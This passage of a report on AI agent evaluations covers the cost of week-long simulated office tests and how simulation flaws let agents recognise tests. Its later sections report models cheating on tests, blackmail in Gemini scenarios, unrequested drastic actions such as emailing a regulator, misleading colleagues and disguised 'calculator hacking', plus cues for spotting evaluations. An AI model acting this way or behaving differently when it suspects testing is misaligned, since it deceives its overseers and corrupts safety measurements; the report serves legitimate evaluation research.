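| Last 100,000 tokens, at full price | 195 million | $1,600 | 395 million | $3,240 |
| Summary whenever the history reaches 100,000 tokens, cached | 120 million | $108 | 240 million | $218 |

The costs include the agent's output. The first two rows are hypothetical, because the history would exceed the model's million-token limit on Wednesday. If the harness summarised the history only when it reached that limit, the week would cost about $260.

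For one week, reading the full history from cache costs less than reading only the last 100,000 tokens at full price, even though the agent reads ten times as much. A window that drops the oldest turn each time has to be read at full price because the beginning of the text changes and no longer matches the cache. In the last row, the harness replaces the history with a 20,000-token summary and then lets it grow for 80 turns. The beginning stays the same during those turns, so it still matches the cache.

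The size of the discount on cached tokens can matter more than the base price. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, only a quarter more than Fable 5.2, and $1 per million cached tokens. The week with a cached full history would cost about $2,075 with Astra, four and a half times as much as with Fable.

Caching is also easy to break by accident. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) warns against putting timestamps or other changing details in an agent's standing instructions. The designer of a simulated office may well put the current time at the top of the prompt. Nothing after it would then match the cache, and the agent would pay at least full price for its whole history on every turn. Putting the time at the end, with the newest message, avoids this. Caches can also expire between turns. If a simulated colleague takes six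 minutes to answer, a five-minute cache expires, and the next turn has to store the history again.

Lumer and colleagues measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching in over 500 sessions of web research with four older models. Caching only the fixed instructions saved about as much as caching everything, and they recommend this approach because it gave more consistent speed gains. But those instructions were 10,000 tokens long and made up most of the repeated text. The purchasing assistant's history would exceed that length after ten turns, so an evaluator following this advice in a week-long test would pay full price for nearly everything.

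### What a cap loses

At 400 turns a day, the last 100,000 tokens cover two simulated hours. By late Monday morning, the assistant can no longer see the first emails of the day. A summary preserves some of their contents, but its writer has to guess what will matter on Thursday.

The agent can look things up again, which takes extra turns. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project whose agents repeatedly started work with an empty context. They spent significant time orienting themselves, so Carlini told them to keep detailed progress files. The purchasing assistant's context would be summarized 24 times in a week. If the assistant needed ten turns after each summary to reread its notes, the episode would be 12% longer.

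A cap also changes what the test measures. If the assistant orders cable twice because the summary left out Monday's order, the harness partly caused the error. The result is fair if the company will use the same harness, but misleading if the evaluator chose a small cap only to save money.

### Colleagues, predicted pages and checks

Simulating the colleagues takes far fewer tokens than having a model predict the result of every turn. If each of the four colleagues answers 25 messages a day and the model reads 20,000 tokens for each reply, the 500 replies in a five-day week take 10 million tokens. Predicting the results of the week's 2,000 turns, each from a 50,000-token state, takes 100 million.

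Both figures grow in proportion to the number of turns only if the prompts stay the same size. If the state gains 50 tokens per turn as orders and emails accumulate, this adds 100 million tokens of reading over the week and 400 million over the fortnight. Token use also grows quadratically for a history-based simulator that rereads the entire episode, as it does for the agent.

Checking can take far fewer tokens when there is a record to check against. Comparing each of the 2,000 observations with a 5,000-token extract from the record takes about 11 million tokens. Without a record, a checker might compare every pair of observations in a separate call, which would take 1,999,000 calls and, at 1,000 tokens per call, 2.0 billion tokens. Caching would hardly help, because the minimum length that providers cache is typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

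Checks can cost half as much if they can wait until the episode is over, because Anthropic gives a discount on requests it can process in batches. A check that has to finish before the agent sees a message doesn't qualify.

### The bill for one week

The next table adds up the cost of these items at Anthropic's prices of 1 December 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, plays the colleagues, predicts the tool results and does the checks, all without caching. It outputs 200 tokens per message, 500 per tool result and 50 per check.

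| Item | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (Fable 5.2, cached, with summaries) | 120 million | $108 |
| Four colleagues | 10 million | $21 |
| Predicted result for every turn | 100 million | $210 |
| Checks against the record | 11 million | $23 |
| Five containers for 14 hours at $0.05 an hour | – | $4 |
| Total | | $366 |

The predicted results cost nearly twice as much as the agent. If ordinary code runs the office software, the week costs $156. Alternatively, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, could predict all the results for about $10, as long as every prompt stayed below 100,000 tokens. Above that length, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request.

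Machines that only hold files and mail cost little. Running the five containers for five full days of wall-clock time would cost $30. Saved copies of the world are also cheap. If each evening's copy takes 10 gigabytes, storing all five would cost about $5 a day at OpenAI's file search storage rate of $0.10 per gigabyte per day.

The agent's output is the least certain figure. Carlini's agents wrote 7 tokens for every 100 they read. At that ratio, the purchasing assistant would write 8.4 million tokens a week, costing $336 instead of $59. The bill leaves out the labour of writing the world and any extra calls that would make it more realistic.

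### How many episodes a test needs

One good week says little about rare failures. If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all go well is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 episodes without a failure, or about $110,000 at $366 each. Ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes and $1.1 million. If one episode does fail, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs roughly 470 episodes to rule out the same 1%.

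The episodes in the sample have to be usable. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of introducing a contradiction, only 13.5% of week-long episodes are free of contradictions. An evaluator who counted only those episodes would have to run about 2,200 to get 300, which would cost over $800,000. Making the world more coherent could be the cheapest way to get a larger sample.

Comparing two agents can take even more episodes. Suppose one agent completes 70% of its week-long episodes and the other 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 1,250 episodes per agent. Grading each episode on many separate checks can reduce that number, because a detailed score contains more information than a pass or fail.

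Chatbot evaluators often save money by dropping questions that barely affect the ranking. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that this can make fixed question sets 100 to 200 times cheaper, but agent tests only 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. It also reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. Running each one eight times would cost about $320,000.

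Shorter episodes can replace long ones when a failure doesn't depend on earlier days. If the harness keeps the full history, five separate days of 400 turns require the model to read 400 million tokens, compared with 2.0 billion for one continuous five-day episode. Most of that reduction disappears if the harness summarises the history.

### Wall-clock time

All 300 episodes can run at once, because nothing in one affects another. The turns within an episode have to run in order, since the assistant can't act on a supplier's answer until it arrives. At 26 seconds per turn, the pace of GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal, 2,000 turns take 14.4 hours, however many computers the evaluator rents.

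Providers limit how much each customer can use, which may prevent all the episodes from running at once. If 300 assistants each read an average of 60,000 tokens every 26 seconds, they process about 41 million tokens a minute. With only 20 episodes running at a time, the whole test would take nine days.

To shorten one episode, the evaluator has to make its turns faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Suppose the model takes 20 of the 26 seconds in each turn and the simulated world takes the other six. Fast mode would cut the turn to 14 seconds and the episode to 7.8 hours, but it would double the agent's bill to $217. Even if the model responded instantly, the episode would take 3.3 hours, because the world would still need six seconds per turn. A check that adds three seconds to every turn costs only $23 over the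 week but lengthens the episode by 1.7 hours.

Some work inside an episode can run in parallel, such as replies from two colleagues who don't need to know each other's answers. In Carlini's project, 16 agents made good progress in parallel while each had a different failing test to fix. But when they began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. They could work in parallel again only after Carlini found a way to give each one different files.

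### A fault on day four

A long run can also break before it ends, for example if a container crashes or the supplier's website loses its database on Thursday. According to Hugging Face, environment errors occurred in about 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, though not every error ruins a run.

Suppose each simulated day has a 10% chance of a fault that makes the rest of the episode useless. Then 41% of weeks break. If the evaluator restarts from Monday each time, the average number of simulated days needed for one complete episode of d days is

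(0.9^(−d) − 1) / 0.1

or 6.9 days for a week and 18.7 for a fortnight. Doubling the length of the episode increases the expected work 2.7 times. With a saved copy from each evening, the evaluator repeats only the day with the fault, and the figures fall to 5.6 and 11.1.

Saved copies can provide more data. For example, continuing from Wednesday evening ten times is a good way to study what an agent does on Thursday. But the ten runs share the same first three days, so they don't count as ten independent episodes among the 300.

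### Published bills from 2026

Few evaluators publish the cost of individual long runs. In July, METR (2026) reported spending up to $10,000 on a single run that lasted five days of wall-clock time. The agents were trying to speed up the training of a small language model, and each had continuous access to 32 H100 graphics processors. Experiments on these processors made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Renting 32 of them for five days would cost about as much as the reported total, $9,600, at the $2.50 an hour per processor that Hugging Face uses in its estimates.

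In the C compiler project, which wasn't an office test, two weeks of work used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000. The purchasing assistant's uncapped week happens to involve the same number of input tokens. Carlini split the compiler work into nearly 2,000 sessions averaging about 1 million input tokens each, so no single history grew for two weeks.

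The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at cybersecurity tasks. The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. One pass of PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face.

Judging by these bills, an episode's length seems a poor guide to its cost unless the evaluator also knows what the agent does. Five days of email and purchasing may cost a few hundred dollars, while five days of training models can cost thirty times as much.

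### Is an hour of agents' work getting more expensive?

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best agents may be getting more expensive per hour of human-equivalent work. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a human expert would need for it.

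Ord read the costs from a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results. Each model's "sweet spot" is the task length at which an hour of its work is cheapest. The hourly cost there ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of one and a half hours, where half of its attempts fail. A separate METR note describes a measure that accounts for failures by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success. On that measure, o3's solved tasks cost $700 an hour.

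In the chart, models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He notes that the chart covers few models and that its cost figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects that larger tasks take more work for anyone. If an agent spends twice as much on a task that takes a person twice as long, its cost relative to the person's stays the same. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from newer models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. The curves illustrating the argument are invented, so they aren't evidence for it. The Decoder reports an AISI finding that the number of tokens a model needs scales with the time a human expert would take.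 This supports the premise, but it doesn't show that the ratio of tokens to human time stays constant.

Greenblatt also found a weakness in Ord's data. METR's curves show what an agent had achieved when someone stopped it early. An agent that knew it had a small budget might have worked differently and finished more for the same money. Ord accepted this point and also replied that the hourly costs at the sweet spots can rise even when a newer model is better at every budget.

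Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that high costs will last. Ord's comparison includes only models that were state of the art at release, while the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On one set of mathematics problems, reaching 27% accuracy took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Because the newer model cost more per token, the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

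The cost of old abilities can fall while the cost of new ones rises. The dispute is about whether the newest agents are becoming more expensive relative to people who could do the same work, and we can't resolve it with curves from agents that were stopped early.

The answer affects test budgets most when episodes get longer because agents can do more. Suppose next year's agent can handle a task that would take a human twice as long. The cost of running the agent doubles if Greenblatt is right, and triples if Ord is right and the hourly price also rises by half. Epoch AI's estimate applies to evaluators who can wait and repeat today's test with a cheaper model of the same ability, not to those who must test the newest model before its release. For evaluators who can wait a year, the $110,000 series of 300 weeks might cost $11,000 to $22,000.

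### METR's measure of spending

METR's July study proposes a way to compare agents and people at every budget. Let s_A(x) be the agent's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score of people with the same budget. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest x at which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

An agent typically gives better value than people below its expenditure horizon, and worse value above it. The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people. An agent that gives better value at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon.

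METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It estimated the human cost of a 1% speedup at very roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model. Six models then worked on the problem. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.5 improved the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.

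The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup cost people $1,000, the horizons would be $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8, reversing their order. At $10,000, they would be $9,400 and $14,400. An evaluator in an office setting would have the same difficulty estimating what a week of a good buyer's work is worth.

The curves are more useful to evaluators than the single number. An agent may look better than people when the test stops at $500 and worse when it stops at $10,000, so a score means little without its budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger token budgets, summaries of long contexts and repeated attempts. It found that fixed budgets can increasingly understate the abilities of newer models, which gain more from large budgets. In AISI's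 cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens would therefore raise it about as much as going from 40 million to 80 million, which takes four times as many extra tokens.

An evaluator can't use a single long episode to measure how an agent's performance changes with the time allowed. METR notes that someone who expects to work for a week may use a different strategy from someone who has a day. A purchasing assistant that knows it has until Friday might spend Monday comparing suppliers and not place an order that day. To find out what it can do in one day, the evaluator has to run a separate one-day test and tell the agent about the deadline.

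METR's measure should include everything the agent spends, such as the cost of tokens and of running experiments. The cost of simulated colleagues, predicted results and consistency checks should be counted separately, because a company using the agent would have its own staff and software and wouldn't need to pay for simulated ones. These simulation costs make up $254 of the $366 for the purchasing assistant's week.

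## How an incoherent world distorts the result

An evaluator who spends less on simulated colleagues, predicted results and consistency checks will probably get a world with more contradictions. These can distort a test in two ways. The agent may behave exactly as it would in a real office and still get the wrong score, or it may conclude that the office is a test or a game and behave differently.

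### Right conduct, wrong score

Suppose the supplier's website loses Tuesday's order for 800 metres of cable. On Thursday the assistant checks the order history, finds no record of it and orders again. On Friday both deliveries arrive, and the assistant fails the test because it went over budget. A good human buyer who saw that page might also have reordered.

An assistant can also pass when it should have failed, and this error is harder to notice. The assistant orders 800 metres when the supplier has only 300, and a language model simulating the website confirms the order, which the real website would have refused. Liu and colleagues found that a simulator can give a believable reply while storing the wrong state, so reading the transcript may not reveal the problem.

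Let p be the share of episodes that an agent would complete in a coherent world, a the chance that a contradiction turns a success into a failure, and b the chance that one turns a failure into a pass. Then

measured success rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose an incoherent world causes agents to fail 20% of the episodes they should pass and to pass 10% of the episodes they should fail. An agent that should pass 90% of episodes then scores 73%, and one that should pass 50% scores 45%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28, so the evaluator needs about twice as many episodes to detect it. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the rate of false failures and b is the rate of false passes.

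Contradictions in a simulated world are unlikely to affect two agents equally. If two files contradict each other, an agent that opens each file independently with 90% probability has an 81% chance of seeing both, while an agent that opens each with 30% probability has a 9% chance. The more careful agent therefore sees more contradictions and could get the lower score.

In one *Trilemma* experiment, a faulty calendar tool spoiled several runs. An employee called Bob was free only at 16:00, and a colleague's agent could use a clash at that hour as an excuse to avoid working with him. But the tool returned an empty day whenever an agent searched with the same start and end date. Bob's agent then treated him as free all day and proposed another time, so the clash never happened. For this reason, the researchers dropped 5 runs of the main version and 3 of the 65 runs of a control version.

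Dropping those runs was reasonable, because Bob's agent triggered the fault and the experiment measured the colleague's agent. Dropping them would have been riskier if the agent under test had triggered it. If only careful agents check their orders and find that the website has lost one, discarding those episodes removes the careful agents' work from the sample. Fixing the fault and rerunning every episode avoids this bias but costs more.

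### How Petri invents a world

Evaluators worried about the second kind of distortion before they began running tests over several days. Apollo Research, an outside AI research organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

Much of the evidence since then comes from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released the same month. The evaluator describes a scenario in a "seed instruction", and a language model called the auditor builds that scenario around the model being tested, called the target. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. Another model then scores the transcript for deception, signs of suspicion and other behaviour.

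If Petri ran the purchasing assistant's office, a single auditor model would play the head of purchasing, the mail server and the supplier's website, and would have to keep them consistent using the text of the audit so far, like the history-based simulators described earlier. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that without enough guidance the auditor can define suspiciously convenient tools, return results that look obviously fake, or behave unlike a real user.

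The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else, for example if the target refuses or voices suspicion. One audit can therefore have several branches, which makes suspicion harder to count. If an audit has three branches and the target voices suspicion in the first two, its rate of suspicion is 0% counting only the last branch, 67% averaged across branches, and 100% if suspicion in any branch is enough. Souly and colleagues report all three figures separately.

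### Two measures of realism

The simpler measure is how often the target says that the situation may be a test. A judge model searches the target's reasoning and messages for such remarks. In the AISI study's research scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Models often mentioned the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and some companies hide their models' reasoning, so this measure probably understates suspicion.

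The other measure is the realism win rate. A judge model receives the transcript of an audit and the transcript of a real session, and has to decide which is more realistic. The evaluator repeats this with N real sessions:

realism win rate = (comparisons in which the judge takes the audit for the real session) / N

A judge that can't tell which of two transcripts comes from a test identifies it correctly about 50% of the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the suspicion an agent voices as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and the judge's success rate as closer to an upper bound. The judge usually knows that one of the transcripts comes from a test, whereas an agent at work has to think of that possibility itself.

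### What made audits more realistic in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Together with more detailed seed instructions, this reduced spoken suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, the new scenarios hid opportunities for bad behaviour among ordinary work, and some targets never noticed them.

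In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They tested the library on reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the work. The target had to fix a program to pass a test that no correct fix could pass, and the user had forbidden changing the test. Across 50 audits, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The share of audits in which the target cheated did not change significantly.

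Kissane and colleagues also examined why the judge identified one of these audits as a test. With the library, the judge cited the audit being "too clean" far less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. They suggest that the auditor has more trouble keeping track of a more complicated environment. If so, adding detail can make a world more realistic but less coherent, though the finding comes from a single scenario.

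Ahlqvist and colleagues spent more computing on each of the auditor's actions instead. In their method, critique refinement, a second copy of the target helps to improve the audit:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a tool result.
2. The copy of the target explains what would make the transcript look more like real use, and the auditor revises the draft.
3. The copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one.
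4. Steps 2 and 3 run again.

The main version does this for four drafts in parallel, then holds a knockout tournament between the four winners. The next table shows win rates with and without it over almost 150 scenarios.

| Target | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

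The win rate roughly tripled for the two Claude models and rose even more for GPT-5.5, but it remained far below 50% for every target. Each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points, so steady gains required exponentially more compute.

If each step takes one model call, each action takes 31 calls instead of one: 12 to write and revise the drafts, 8 for the critiques, and 11 for the comparisons. If each call cost as much as one predicted result in the purchasing assistant's week, the cost of those results would rise from $210 to about $6,500. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest refining only a few crucial turns, but they did not test this.

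The method can also weaken the test. A realistic day at work usually contains no temptation to do anything wrong, so pressure towards realism tends to remove the situation the evaluator wants to study. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the audit kept to its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73, mainly because GPT-5.5 mentioned the audit's specific purpose in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

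Another technique is to run the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with its genuine instructions and tools, while the auditor still plays the user and invents the tool results. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets stayed at 3% or below.

### Objections to the win rate

In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon found that judges were more likely to accept an audit as real if it was the second of the two transcripts. Changing the order moved the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

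Showing each audit in both positions removes that bias, but the win rate still depends on whether judges see transcripts separately or in pairs. When the same judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, every audit scored lower than every real session, which implies a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons, the balanced win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Apparently, a transcript that a judge recognises as a test when rating it alone can seem more plausible next to another one.

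Menon used only ten audits, ten real sessions and two judges, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere. They are still large enough to matter for Kissane and colleagues' 32.8%, which also came from a Sonnet 4.5 judge. The rise from 4.6% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since both came from the same method and their two other measures of realism also improved. Single ratings can also be wrong, as Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real sessions as tests.

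### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

Souly and colleagues separated suspicion caused by an unusual task, such as a request to weaken a safety system, from suspicion caused by tools, users or results that make the environment look artificial. To isolate the environment's effect, they summarised real coding sessions at AISI and had an improved version of Petri simulate the same tasks. Any difference in suspicion between the real and simulated sessions then had to come mainly from the simulation.

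On these ordinary tasks, the tested models could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could identify scenarios in which they could sabotage safety research, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. A shutdown scenario in Kissane and colleagues' study shows the same limit. Using real materials alone left its win rate near 0%, rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

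Newer models seem better at detecting simulations. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding tasks, and neither of their techniques on its own reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The two studies used different simulators and different real sessions, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress in detection. Still, an evaluator shouldn't rely on the earlier near-chance result when testing a current model.

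The purchasing assistant's task, buying cable, is ordinary, which partly helps the designers because suspicion would have to come mostly from the surroundings, which they control. Anthropic lists inconsistent tool responses, along with implausible users and obvious traps, among the environmental cues that designers can generally avoid.

*Trilemma* gives more detail on what agents notice in a simulated office. Two data scientists privately want to avoid Bob because of past harassment, and their agents have to negotiate who works with him without revealing the reason. A judge model searched the reasoning of 350 agents, five in each of 70 runs. It found that 90 (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. Another 38 (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated. Most of their remarks concerned the clock, which moved forward with every tool call. One agent worked out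 that each check for new messages took about five seconds, so four minutes equalled about 48 checks.

Some of these agents noticed the artificial clock without suspecting a test. Models from the GLM family accounted for 30 of the 38 agents that noticed only the simulation, but 6 of the 90 that suspected more than a simulation. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of those 90. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the cue. *SayDo* similarly reports that models in robot simulations rarely remarked that their surroundings were artificial, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

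Some agents in *Trilemma* blamed an odd message or timestamp on the simulation. Nine agents running on Qwen3.8-flash suspected a test, and for six of them such a remark was the only evidence of suspicion. These remarks are the closest the experiment comes to showing that inconsistencies cause suspicion, but it included no planted inconsistencies to test this.

The study also shows that a search for suspicion can easily overcount it. The judge collected 3,768 possibly relevant sentences, but only 38% treated the world as constructed. Many of the others accurately described the agents' situation, for example by noting that the agent acts on someone's behalf or wakes up when a message arrives.

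### Better, worse or no different

Evaluators usually worry that a suspicious model will behave better than it would in real use, and some results support this. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where they voiced suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of episodes where it did not. Anthropic has also reported that Claude misbehaves more when researchers alter its internal activity to suppress suspicion. This is stronger evidence that suspicion causes better behavior, although the alteration may have side effects.

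Other results point the opposite way. In *CheatBench* (2026), the cheating rate was 74.6% among agents that suspected a test of their honesty and 62.3% among the rest. A task with an obvious shortcut may encourage both suspicion and cheating, so this difference doesn't show that suspicion caused the cheating.

A team at Google DeepMind found that Gemini's behaviour varied with how its reasoning described the situation. The tests included scenarios in which it could falsify records, read the answer to a guessing game from a file, or blackmail an employee. Gemini behaved unethically less often when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when its reasoning described a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences. In some runs it treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution. The team warns that these associations don't prove that Gemini's beliefs caused its actions.

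When an order vanishes from the supplier's website, the purchasing assistant's reaction may depend on how it interprets the disappearance. If it suspects an honesty test, it may report the discrepancy with unusual care. If it sees a puzzle, it may look for a way around the budget. If it decides nobody is really paying, it may order the cable again. In each case, the evaluator would learn how the assistant behaves in a test, a puzzle or a game rather than in an office.

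Suspecting a test may also make no difference to how often agents mislead. Among the agents of the two data scientists in *Trilemma*, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test made false or misleading statements (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that noticed nothing (74%). Most of the difference came from the two DeepSeek models, which accounted for most of the suspicious agents and misled their colleagues about as often when they suspected nothing. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

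More realistic audits can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to suspicion. With critique refinement, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in the scenarios. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The refined audits were less dramatic and gave it someone to contact, so it had less reason to take such steps.

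Evaluators therefore can't treat a suspicious agent's score as a lower or an upper limit on its misbehaviour in real use. It helps to report conduct separately for episodes where the agent voices suspicion and episodes where it doesn't, provided the comparison stays within one model and one task. Even then, some agents in the second group may have been suspicious without saying so.

### Does suspicion grow with episode length?

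No published study appears to have measured how suspicion changes with episode length while keeping everything else the same. The claim that accumulated contradictions make agents suspicious over a long test is therefore an inference from evidence that longer episodes contain more contradictions and that judges use inconsistent results to recognise tests.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that suspicion intensified over one continuous session with each simulated character. But the session was a series of test questions, which one character called a "lightning round". Each character also answered each question only once. The growing number of questions may have revealed the test even without a contradiction.

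In *SayDo*, models voiced suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes but 6% of multi-turn episodes in which they controlled a robot. The episodes differed in format as well as length, and a robot that responds to commands may be more convincing than a written question.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether longer audits raise more suspicion. When they let the auditor run for 235 turns over several branches instead of 30, the branches they selected were three to five times as long as ordinary audits, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion in them. Critique refinement also made audits longer, but suspicion fell. Longer audits can evidently raise less suspicion if the auditor takes more care with each action.

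Agents may also attribute a contradiction to something other than a test, such as a careless colleague, a software bug or even a crime. One vending-machine agent took its daily fees for a crime and reported them to the FBI. A judge looks for signs of a test because it is instructed to, but an agent busy with an order may never connect the contradiction with a test.

The realism win rate is hard to use on a week-long episode. The purchasing assistant's full history is too long for most recent Claude models to read at once, and the judge would need a real history of similar length for comparison. Otherwise the judge could identify the test by its length, as one did in a trial by Kissane and colleagues. Short excerpts would fit but would hide any contradiction between Monday's events and Thursday's.

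A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. The evaluator could save the purchasing office at turn 100 and at turn 1,900, then continue each copy with and without the same planted contradiction. If suspicion rose only in the copies with the contradiction, the experiment would show an effect of incoherence. If suspicion was higher at turn 1,900 even without the contradiction, the more likely cause would be length or the events of the week. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of runs where the agent voices suspicion takes about 200 runs per version. Continuing a run for 100 turns costs about $18, so the four versions would cost roughly $15,000, plus the cost of creating enough different histories to start from.

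## Replacing the simulated world with recorded or real activity

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by simulating less of the office. They can have a new model continue from records of real work, start a simulated episode several days in, or let the agent run a small real business under close supervision. None of these methods shows everything a full simulated week would.

### Replaying real conversations

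Companies that already run a model have a large store of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used such conversations to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
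2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grading model label each response for the known kinds. The share of responses with a label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding work and conversations with attached files, so it provides little direct evidence about office agents. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour included lying about tools and producing forbidden sexual content.

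OpenAI's older method tests a new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the older method in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16.

Replay also forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 worked nearly as well, and replay was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is therefore most useful when the new model behaves very differently from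 the old one, which an evaluator can't know in advance.

Replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so predicting no change from that model would have been off by a factor of only about three.

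To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because the model matched the conversations, any remaining error must have come from the imitation of ChatGPT's working environment. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations showed how much error came from using another model's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating responses differed from the software serving real users, and has since fixed this.

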